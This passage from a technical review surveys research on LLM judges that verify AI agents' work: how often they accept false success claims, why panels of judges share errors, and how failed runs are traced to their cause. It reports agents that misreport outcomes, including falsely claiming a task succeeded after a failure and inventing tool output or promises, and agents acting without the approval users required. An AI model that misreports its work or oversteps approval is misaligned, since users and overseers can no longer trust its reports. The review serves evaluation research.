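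A much simpler program did better. It counts words and short phrases in the trajectory and learns from labelled runs which ones go with false claims. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83, and it took about a millisecond per run instead of four seconds. It had the advantage of learning from runs with known outcomes, which a company without goal states would have to label by hand. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67.

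Advani also reports that if each flagged a tenth of runs, the program would find 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the program and about 45% of those used to test the judge. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs. The AUROC figures are a sounder basis for comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

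### What screenshots add

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had already found that judges tend to accept an agent's own account. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents that use websites, and twelve judges assessed the same runs. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted had failed. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted this claim. In another run, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge concluded that it had made the purchase.

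Extra input didn't reliably help these judges. GPT-4o mini's precision as a judge was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with a text description of the page's structure, and 62.1% with both.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, at 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the successful runs. Some required an exact match, so an agent that answered "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. On these tasks, a team would have to choose between a judge that accepted too many runs and a rule-based check that rejected too many.

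More recent results are better. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 human-labelled runs by agents that operate phones. A simple judge built on Gemini 3 Flash was right 90.9% of the time when given up to 48 screenshots per run. Across four models, providing 48 screenshots instead of only the final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Using 192 screenshots, with the resolution lowered to keep the total number of pixels the same, reduced accuracy by three to four points.

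Phone tasks are probably easier to judge than customer service, because the screen usually shows what the agent changed, whereas an airline transcript shows a booking only if the agent looked it up. When the screen hides the relevant data, it helps to give the judge direct access to the data, as *OpenComputer* showed with its verifier and Shi and colleagues showed with their tool-using judges.

### Giving the judge the right answer

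*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge always does better when it sees the correct answer, as it would if missing information were the only problem. It used 3,808 synthetic business tasks, each written in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions describe the task more vaguely, but the correct tool calls stay the same. Five models wrote sequences of tool calls for these tasks, without a customer or a working database, and six judges marked them.

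A judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A program marked the same four points by comparing the calls with the correct ones. If the program's mark is p and the judge's is ℓ, their alignment on that point is

1 − |p − ℓ|,

which Verma and colleagues average over the four points and all the tasks. If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, the alignment is 0.75. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the judge was right 80% of the time.

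Alignment fell as the requests became vaguer, and it fell about 1.5 times faster when the judge had no correct answer to consult. On hard tasks without the answer, Verma and colleagues report that all six judges ended up between 77% and 82% for four of the five agents, though their detailed results for those agents range from 75.9% to 84.6%. For any one agent, the best and worst judges were at most about three points apart, even though the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4.

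Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that a more capable model can't overcome, but their scoring method may explain part of it. The prompt told the judges to give full marks by default. A judge that always gives full marks has an alignment equal to the agent's average mark from the program, so judges that rarely depart from the default will all score about the same. When they changed the default to half marks, average alignment rose by no more than one point for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. The ceiling for weak agents therefore depends partly on the prompt. The ceiling for strong agents changed little, but a better judge might still exceed it.

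Showing judges the correct answer helped some and hurt others. Averaged over all agents and difficulty levels, alignment rose from 85.6% to 89.1% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, but fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The losses were mostly in the scores for the order of tool calls. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges followed the correct answer too closely and marked down other orders that would have worked equally well.

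To test this explanation, the researchers gave two judges the correct answer to a different task. On hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.9% with the right answer, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the judge relied on whatever reference it received. However, a judge that compared the calls with an unrelated answer should have rejected nearly all of them, and its alignment should have fallen much further. It seems more likely that having a reference changed how Gemini marked, whatever the reference contained. QwQ-32B scored between 84.4% and 84.6% in all three conditions, so even the right answer made almost no difference to it on hard tasks.

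The ranking of the judges also depends on whether a program or a person marks the work. When a human annotator replaced the program on 120 hard tasks, QwQ-32B fell from first place to fourth and GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, came first. The annotator and the program agreed on 92.7% of the marks overall but on only 82.5% of those for arguments. The gap arose because the program penalised extra arguments that the tool allowed, while the annotator accepted them.

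## Whether adding judges adds information

If one judge misses forbidden changes, a company might add more judges and let them vote, so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the verdict. This works only if the other judges notice what the first one missed.

### The case for a panel

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. Suppose each judge is right about 80% of episodes. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

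0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

With five judges the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

Both conditions matter. If three judges are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80% of the time. If the judges err independently but each is right on only 40% of some type of episode, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do even worse. Im's judge passed all 11 episodes with a forbidden change, so a panel of similar judges would probably have passed them too.

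In 2024 Verga and colleagues applied the idea to language models with PoLL, a panel of smaller models from different developers. The panel outperformed a single large judge on six datasets and cost less. Some agent tests now use small panels. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which classifies agents' errors in using tools, takes a majority vote of one rule-based program and two judges. To reduce shared blind spots, the judges come from different developers and have differently worded prompts, but both judges read the same trace.

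### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the independence assumption on nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges answered 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

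To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. Suppose every judge's record has variance σ² and every pair of records has correlation φ. The average of k records then has variance

(σ² / k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average of n independent records would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

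n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This is how many independent judges the panel is worth once its shared errors are counted. It equals k if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes.

As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.56 here. A team could add any number of judges with the same correlation, and together they would still be worth fewer than three independent ones. Five of the nine judges were already worth 1.96 votes on average.

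Judges can err together because some items are hard. To account for this, Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but kept the real judges' error patterns on easy, medium and hard items. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the accuracy lost because the real judges didn't vote independently, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three.

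Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which makes answers more random) barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes. Using judges from different developers helped little, because pairs from different families had a mean correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for pairs from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

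Faulty reference labels could make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because a wrong label counts every judge that answers correctly as wrong. All nine judges disagreed with the reference label on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen that label. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Ambiguous items therefore explain some of the correlation but not most of it.

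### The panel and its best member

Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where they choose the better of two answers. The last column below shows the results for the simulated panel of independent judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
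| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that chance could explain. But a team needs labelled items to learn which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges' error rates on MNLI imply an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge. A team without labels therefore has a reason to prefer a panel to a judge picked at random. This fits the PoLL result, since Kohli points out that the PoLL study compared panels with the average judge.

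Giving better judges more weight did little to help. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy on labelled items, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The best result from these two methods came on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

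Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable than it looks. The nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

### Using the pattern of agreement

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that the way judges agree can carry information. Kohli's conclusion that the weakness lies in the votes and not in the method of counting them therefore isn't true in general.

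They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let Y be the true label of an item, 0 or 1, and let Jⱼ be judge j's vote, also 0 or 1. The probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ hⱼ Jⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ Jⱼ Jₖ ),

where hⱼ is judge j's tendency to vote 1 and Wⱼₖ is the tendency of judges j and k to vote 1 together. Both can depend on Y. Ordinary weighted voting assumes that every W is zero. If the W values are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that take the overlap between judges into account. If they differ, the best rule must also consider which judges agree with one another.

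For example, suppose that judges split about evenly between "pass" and "fail" on correct episodes. On faulty ones, nearly all of them vote the same way, but they are as likely to pass the episode as to fail it. Each judge is then right only half the time. A method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes, so it can do no better than always choosing the more common label. A method that uses the size of the majority can detect the faulty episodes because their votes are lopsided. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases the second method's error rate falls towards zero as the number of judges grows, while the first method's never improves.

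Their other main theorem covers judges that are each right more than half the time. Here too, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors on a fixed share of items, however many judges vote. On those items the judges err together, and the method treats their agreement as strong evidence.

They then tested six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The software estimated all the weights from the votes, without using the correct labels.

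| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same W for both labels | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote contradict Kohli's broader claim that no weighting scheme can get more out of such a panel. The effective number of votes measures how much an average of the votes varies, not all the information in them. The methods Kohli tested also score each judge's vote separately, so they can't use information that lies in the combination of votes.

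The two sets of measurements are compatible, however. They come from different tasks and mostly different judges, and the Ising model was compared with other ways of voting, not with the best single judge, to which Kohli's panels usually lost. The theorems also assume that the true pattern of dependence between judges is known, but a team has to estimate it. The fullest model has 42 parameters to estimate for six judges and 90 for nine. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, which a company could collect from live traffic but not from a test with 50 tasks.

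### Shared errors on agent runs

The items in both studies were short texts, with no customer, tool calls or policy document. Judges could be more independent on agent trajectories, because different models may overlook different details in a long record, or less independent, if the record lacks a fact that every judge needs. The evidence from agents' work doesn't include an effective number of votes, but it shows that voting helps in some cases and that judges err together in others.

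*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,458 judge decisions with human labels. Each decision was whether a research report or a coding trajectory met one specific requirement. The paper scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on requirements that were met and on those that were not. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89.4% on coding, from GPT-5.4, so even the strongest judges made errors that a vote might correct. Majority voting improved accuracy, though each added vote helped less. This is evidence that voting can help in judging agents' work, but the test favoured voting because Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that nobody could check from the available material.

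Agreement can also help a team decide which verdicts to trust. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risks while acting, five judges labelled 243 samples. Individually, they matched the reference labels 63.0% to 74.1% of the time, but on the 86 samples where all five agreed, they matched 97.7% of the time. These figures imply that on the other 157 samples, the best judge was right about 61% of the time and the worst about 44%. A team could accept the unanimous verdicts and have a person review the rest, which would be nearly two thirds of the samples.

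Adding judges helps less with errors that all the judges share. Li (*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 2026) reanalysed 1,106 of the website runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled. All 15 automatic evaluators were more likely to accept failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. All 15 were less likely to accept failed runs by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, by an average of 6.7 points. A vote among these evaluators would probably still favour the stronger agent.

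With only four agents, that pattern could be a coincidence, but Li found it again among 35 coding agents, whose work could be checked by running tests. Each of three judges accepted failed attempts more often when they came from agents that were better at the tasks. By contrast, when four judges compared two customer-service agents on τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores, and a panel could have outvoted that judge.

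Asking the same model several times is easier to set up than using different models, but its errors are likely to overlap even more. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi ran the 14B step-checking judge three times on each trajectory, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This raised the time per trajectory from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds with no measurable gain. The vote caught 84.3% of the planted faults, compared with 85.7% for a single run without randomness.

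Most of the faults the vote missed were invented promises in the agent's reply. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those cases, none of the judge's three runs flagged the fault, and in the other ten only one did. Flagging an episode whenever any run did would have caught 18 promises instead of 8, but it would have doubled the false alarms from 1% to 2% of correct episodes. If 5% of episodes were faulty, the share of flags that were right would fall from 82% to 70%. The experiment used one small model, so it doesn't rule out gains from repeating a judge whose verdicts vary more.

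Even a different type of model may make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, on texts such as essays and dialogue. Three language models repeated 58.4% of one decision model's errors, compared with the 27.1% expected if errors were independent. Adding the decision model as a fourth judge never significantly improved the results.

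### Two judges that agree on the ranking

Two judges can agree closely and still both be wrong. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that act before the user asks in Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment. It ran each of 23 combinations of model and harness 90 times. Two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, scored all 2,070 runs from the same prompts and records.

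The two judges' average scores for each combination correlated at 0.993 for the quality of the work, 0.950 for its timing and 0.980 for how much a user would trust the agent. The judges agreed less on individual runs. They agreed 89.7% of the time on whether an agent had put the urgent task first and explicitly postponed the other, but mostly because both usually said no, so Cohen's κ was only 0.438.

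Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a judge's score for a run is the sum of the agent's true quality T, an error B that both judges share, and a random error of the judge's own. Averaging 90 runs shrinks the random error by a factor of about 9.5 (√90) but leaves B unchanged, so both judges' averages end up close to T + B. The averages will correlate strongly even if B is large, as it might be if both judges reward confident wording.

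Gemini was also more lenient than Qwen, despite the high correlations. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini gave the agents' work an average of 0.597 for being correct and supported by the records, while Qwen gave it 0.427. A company that required an average of 0.5 would pass the agents if it used Gemini and fail them if it used Qwen. The correlation of 0.993 for quality is high partly because that score includes programmed checks, whose results don't depend on the judge.

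The trust ratings may contain this kind of shared error. In a separate study, Oh and colleagues showed 30 people written accounts of agents that did correct work but sometimes acted without the approval the user had asked for. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. The judges seemed far more forgiving, giving Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, although it chose the degree of independence the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks. The people and the judges assessed different material, and an agent can be competent and still overstep, so the comparison is only suggestive.

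Li gives a more direct example of judges agreeing but being wrong. Three judges all rated a coding agent 10 to 16 points higher when its model changed from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Running the tests showed an improvement of 4.0 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

### More readers or more evidence

If the evidence looks the same for a correct episode and a faulty one, no method of combining votes, including the Ising model, can tell them apart. More judges can help a team get closer to the best possible reading of a transcript, but they can't supply a booking date that the transcript leaves out.

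A check can add information if it reads something the judges don't. In *CXBench*, for example, programmed rules caught 38 false passes that the judge had missed. But such a check may contribute little if it gets only one vote among many.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges read 3,241 computer programs written by language models and vote on whether each was correct. The majority was right 82.44% of the time. Shu then ran about a fifth of the available tests on each program and replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result. The effective number of votes didn't change measurably, but accuracy rose by 1.82 percentage points.

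The whole gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3, because replacing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. Larger majorities accounted for 370 of the panel's 569 errors. When the test result always replaced a vote on the majority side, accuracy reached 85.62%. The test result alone was right 87.60% of the time.

Shu's results show a weakness in using the effective number of votes to decide what to add. It is an average over all items, so it can understate the value of a check that helps on the few where the panel is divided. The results also show that a majority vote can waste good evidence. However, the comparison favours the tests, because the full set of tests defined which programs were correct. Every correct program therefore passed the fifth of the tests that Shu ran, so this check could never reject one.

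Another approach is to count independent sources instead of votes. If three judges all rely on the same outdated account balance, their approvals count as one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result on payments in which counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

The same problem can arise in a mixed panel like that of *ToolFailBench*, where two judges who misread a trace in the same way can outvote the program. Letting the judges overrule the program may be reasonable when the program is too literal, for example when it rejects a correct paraphrase, and *ToolFailBench* added judges for this reason. It makes less sense when the program has found a duplicate refund in the database and the judges have read only the conversation.

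## Assigning blame from the record of a failed run

After an evaluator rejects an episode, an engineer has to decide what to repair, and the log is the obvious place to look. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue that execution logs already contain evidence of where a run went wrong and why. On this view, a person or a judge who reads a good enough log can find the part at fault.

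Reading the log works for live conversations, which nobody can repeat with the same customer, and doesn't require a working copy of the company's systems. People do it slowly, taking an average of 20 minutes to label each failed τ-bench episode in Barke and colleagues' study. A GPT-5 judge costs about five cents per log.

### Four meanings of "tool failure"

An engineer who hears that "the tool failed" could take this to mean any of four things:

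| Meaning | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The tool broke | The refund service times out | An error message |
| The tool returned wrong data without an error | A lookup returns the wrong booking date | A normal result |
| The tool had a bad description | The description doesn't say that amounts are in cents, so the agent refunds 50 cents instead of $50 | A valid call and a normal result |
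| The model misused a sound tool | The agent enters an order number where the description asks for a product code | A call that contradicts the description |

Each kind of failure needs a different repair, such as retraining the model when the agent enters the wrong number or making a service more reliable when it times out.

A timeout is easy to spot in a log. Wrong data and bad tool descriptions are harder to spot because the agent's next action looks like its own mistake. If a lookup returns the wrong date and the agent cancels a booking that the policy protects, a reader can detect the tool's error only by comparing the result with the airline's records. To detect a bad description, the reader needs to see the description and know how the tool actually behaves.

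### Labels for who was at fault

Sierra's τ-bench repository includes a script that assigns blame automatically. A language model reads a failed episode and attributes the fault to the user, the agent or the environment. It then chooses one of four fault types: a partly completed goal, a wrong tool, a wrong argument or an unintended action. According to the documentation, these labels may be inaccurate. They are also coarse, since "environment" covers broken tools, wrong data and bad descriptions, and none of the four fault types fits these problems.

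*When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the cause of an error from the agent's response to it. Its test, TRACE, labels tool use in each conversation as correct, incorrect because of the agent, or incorrect because of a tool error. A second label records whether the agent responded appropriately. Suppose an email service fails. If the agent says so and suggests an alternative, the tool was at fault and the agent responded appropriately. If the agent replies "Email successfully sent", the tool still caused the first error, but the agent is to blame for the false report.

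A third label records whether the user was satisfied, as the user in the second case might well be. TRACE contains 566 conversations covering 26 situations. The hardest are those in which a satisfied user doesn't know that something went wrong. SPUR, a method that looks for signs of satisfaction, caught at most 2% of these. Shourya and colleagues' method, which also considers the tools and the agent's conduct, caught 32% or 42%, depending on the model it used. A reward model, which learns to score text from human preferences, caught 70% but also rejected 18% of the good conversations.

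These evaluators only had to decide whether a conversation was good overall, so their scores don't show whether they could distinguish a tool's error from an agent's. The fault labels came from the situation each conversation was written to fit, not from reading logs. Language models wrote the conversations, and people or a judge then checked that each one matched its situation. Even when given a description of the intended fault, the two groups of human annotators agreed on only 80.7% of the conversations, with a Cohen's κ of 0.385.

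*ToolFailBench* classifies what a model does with a working tool. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the model needs a tool whose result contradicts a value the model may have memorised, so the answer shows whether the model relied on the tool. The labels are a skipped tool, an ignored result and invented output (details the tool never returned). The other 250 tasks need no tool and test whether the model calls one anyway.

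| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented output | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The two models in the middle have similar rates of clean tool use but need different fixes. Qwen2.5-7B should call tools more often. Llama-3.1-70B calls them on most tasks that don't need them, and when a task does need one, it is more likely to ignore the result.

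Under all these labels, the failure counts as the model's, which is fair in a test where the tool is right by definition. In a live service, an agent that ignores an implausible result may be protecting the customer from wrong data, and the log would look the same. A fault outside the model can also lead to a skipped-tool label, because that label applies whenever the log contains no valid, executed call. The benchmark's designer excluded one model from the results because a fault in the software that formats and decodes its text had made its output invalid. If nobody had noticed the fault, the model might have been labelled as refusing to use tools.

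### What MCP-Atlas counts as tool-related

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) diagnosed failures on a much larger scale. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks that require real online services, such as search engines, databases and maps. A judge compared each final answer with a list of facts it should contain. If an answer covered less than 75% of those facts, a judge read the log alongside a reference solution and chose the main reason for the failure from a list of 11.

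Of about 6,900 failures, 63.3% were "cognitive", such as stopping too early or misunderstanding the task, and 36.7% were "tool-related". The second figure could suggest that unreliable tools caused more than a third of the failures, but the category consists of four things a model can do wrong:

| Tool-related failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The model called no tool although it needed one | 10.5% |
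| A tool returned an error and the model repeated the call, looped or gave up | 10.3% |
| The model chose a tool that couldn't answer the question | 9.0% |
| The model chose the right tool but entered wrong or missing values | 6.9% |

The prompt requires the judge to choose one of the 11 reasons, and none of them is a fault in a tool, the harness or the task. "Tool-related" therefore means that the model misused its tools. Even when a service returned an error, the judge could record only that the model had failed to recover.

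This restriction matters because some failures had other causes. The services were live, so they sometimes returned temporary errors or refused requests that came too fast. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs failed because of the test's limit of 100 tool calls, and that mistakes in the lists of facts could lower even a perfect agent's score. The judge had to attribute these failures to the model too.

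A smaller dataset gives some idea of how common such cases can be. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on 203 of the same tasks, and 100 runs failed. Before labelling the errors, they removed 12 runs in which the agent hadn't caused the failure. In these runs, either the log was empty or the only cause was a search service that always timed out. The share could be very different for other models and services. Removing the runs made sense for studying agents' mistakes, but the remaining 88 can't be used to test whether a method would recognise a broken service.

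The MCP-Atlas categories are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41.4% of its failures, and the newer GPT-5.5 in only 3.6%. But the share of failures in which the model had the right information and combined it wrongly rose from 11.2% to 19.8%. The shares of other failures rise when one kind becomes rare, but the pass rates imply that the number of runs in which the model combined information wrongly also rose, from about 33 to about 49.

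### Searching for the decisive step

Many researchers look for the step at which a run went wrong instead of the component responsible. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }.

The definition is meant to separate the error that mattered from the others. Barke and colleagues found 295 errors in 44 failed runs by a team of agents that browse the web and open files. Listing them all would leave an engineer with nearly seven possible causes per run, on average.

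*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two measures of success. Step accuracy is how often a method names the exact step at fault. Agent accuracy is how often the named step belongs to the agent at fault, which is easier to get right because one agent may take many steps. Customer service often involves only one agent, so step accuracy is more informative there.

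Zhang and colleagues introduced the problem in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. According to Yeh and colleagues, even the best reasoning models of the time found the step labelled as the cause of the failure in fewer than 15% of runs.

Some of those misses may be due to doubtful labels. To apply the definition strictly, an annotator would have to replace the suspected step with a correct one and rerun the rest. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators working from a written log can't do this and have to imagine what would have happened. They also note that several errors can jointly cause a failure, so correcting any one of them may not prevent it. They therefore label every step that was wrong, stayed uncorrected and contributed to the failure.

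Barke and colleagues look for the earliest error from which the agent never recovers, and they disagree with some Who&When labels. In one run, the agents recovered from the labelled error by switching from their web browser to their file reader. They later invented a file path and did not recover from that error.

Like a human annotator, the judge in *DeFA* (2026) assesses whether a correct alternative was possible at each suspected step and would have led to success. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings incorrectly at step 16, and the wrong count appeared in the answer at step 19. The judge chose step 16, as the human annotators had. It did not rerun the task, so its choice rests on a prediction that correcting step 16 would have led to success.

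### Checking each step before asking the judge

Barke and colleagues' method, AgentRx, gives the judge more evidence:

1. A language model turns the tools' specifications and the policy document, if there is one, into checks that apply throughout the run.
2. At each step, it writes further checks based on what has happened so far. If a tool returned a list of T-shirts and the agent told the customer that 11 were available, a check recounts the list.
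3. A program, or a language model where the check needs interpretation, applies the checks and records each violation with its evidence.
4. A judge reads the log and the violations, then names the decisive step and one of nine causes.

The table shows how often GPT-5 found the exact step, with and without this help. It gives the best of several AgentRx settings for each type of run, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

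| Failed runs | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop tasks (39 runs) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents (42 runs) | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (44 runs) | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections (45 runs) | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The high scores on cloud incidents are less impressive because half of those runs had three steps or fewer. τ-bench runs typically had 36 steps, so finding the exact step 42.7% of the time is far better than guessing, but it still means blaming the wrong step in more than half of the failures.

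Naming the cause was also difficult. On the τ-bench runs, the judge alone was right 30.8% of the time and AgentRx 47.0%. Always choosing the most common cause would have been right 33.3% of the time.

The most common cause was "under-specified user intent", meaning that the agent lacked information it needed at that point. It accounted for 13 of the 39 failures, and in two more the agent had no tool for the request. These 15 are the cases where the fault may lie with the user or the task. The judge labelled none of them correctly, whether or not it was given the recorded violations. It did much better on causes that lie with the model, such as misreading a tool's output. A team that relied on such a judge would probably blame the model too often.

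The checks themselves can point to the wrong cause. In one cloud incident, a database query failed because the service was unreachable. Most of the recorded violations concerned whether the agent had used the right query and selected the right group of servers, which made the outage look like the agent's mistake. However, in the one τ-bench failure with a broken system, the judge identified the cause in two of three attempts when it had the violations, and in none when it had only the list of causes.

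### Late symptoms and current accuracy

Judges often choose a step that comes too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 often named a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting the final answer. It also found that some runs had several plausible points of failure. Late errors are often easier to see than the one that caused them. A wrong argument in a tool call may look reasonable, while the failed retries fill the log with error messages.

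Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use this pattern to trace errors back to their source. Their method, SOAP, has an open language model read the run and gives each step i a score S(i) based on the model's internal representation of it. Steps that resemble ordinary ones less receive higher scores. It then adds evidence from later steps:

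S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i),

where B(i) is a weighted average of the later steps' scores and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Later steps count for more if the model paid more attention to step i when reading them. A plausible early step can therefore receive a high score if suspicious later steps depend on it.

The table compares the step accuracy of SOAP with that of two methods that use GPT-4o. In the first, GPT-4o reads the whole log and names the step it blames. In the second, ErrorProbe, one stage analyses the run and another verifies the result.

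| Test | GPT-4o, one reading | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 14.8% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 6.9% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 28.4% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 16.3% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% |

Accuracy has improved since 2025, but on four of the five sets the best of these methods missed more than half of the decisive steps. Some sets are also small, and the 34.5% score represents only about 10 of 29 runs.

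This task is also difficult for models newer than GPT-4o. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 TraceElephant logs to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs. Zhu and Pu had cut long requests in the logs to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

Asking a strong model to find the errors in a failed run can be worse than guessing. Yeh and colleagues measured how well the steps each method flagged matched the labelled errors in their 88 failed runs. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 18, compared with 26 for choosing one step at random. A small program trained only on successful runs scored 44, but a standard method for finding unusual data came close, at 41. Yeh and colleagues caution that an unusual step isn't necessarily the cause of a failure.

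### Which parts of a log reveal the origin

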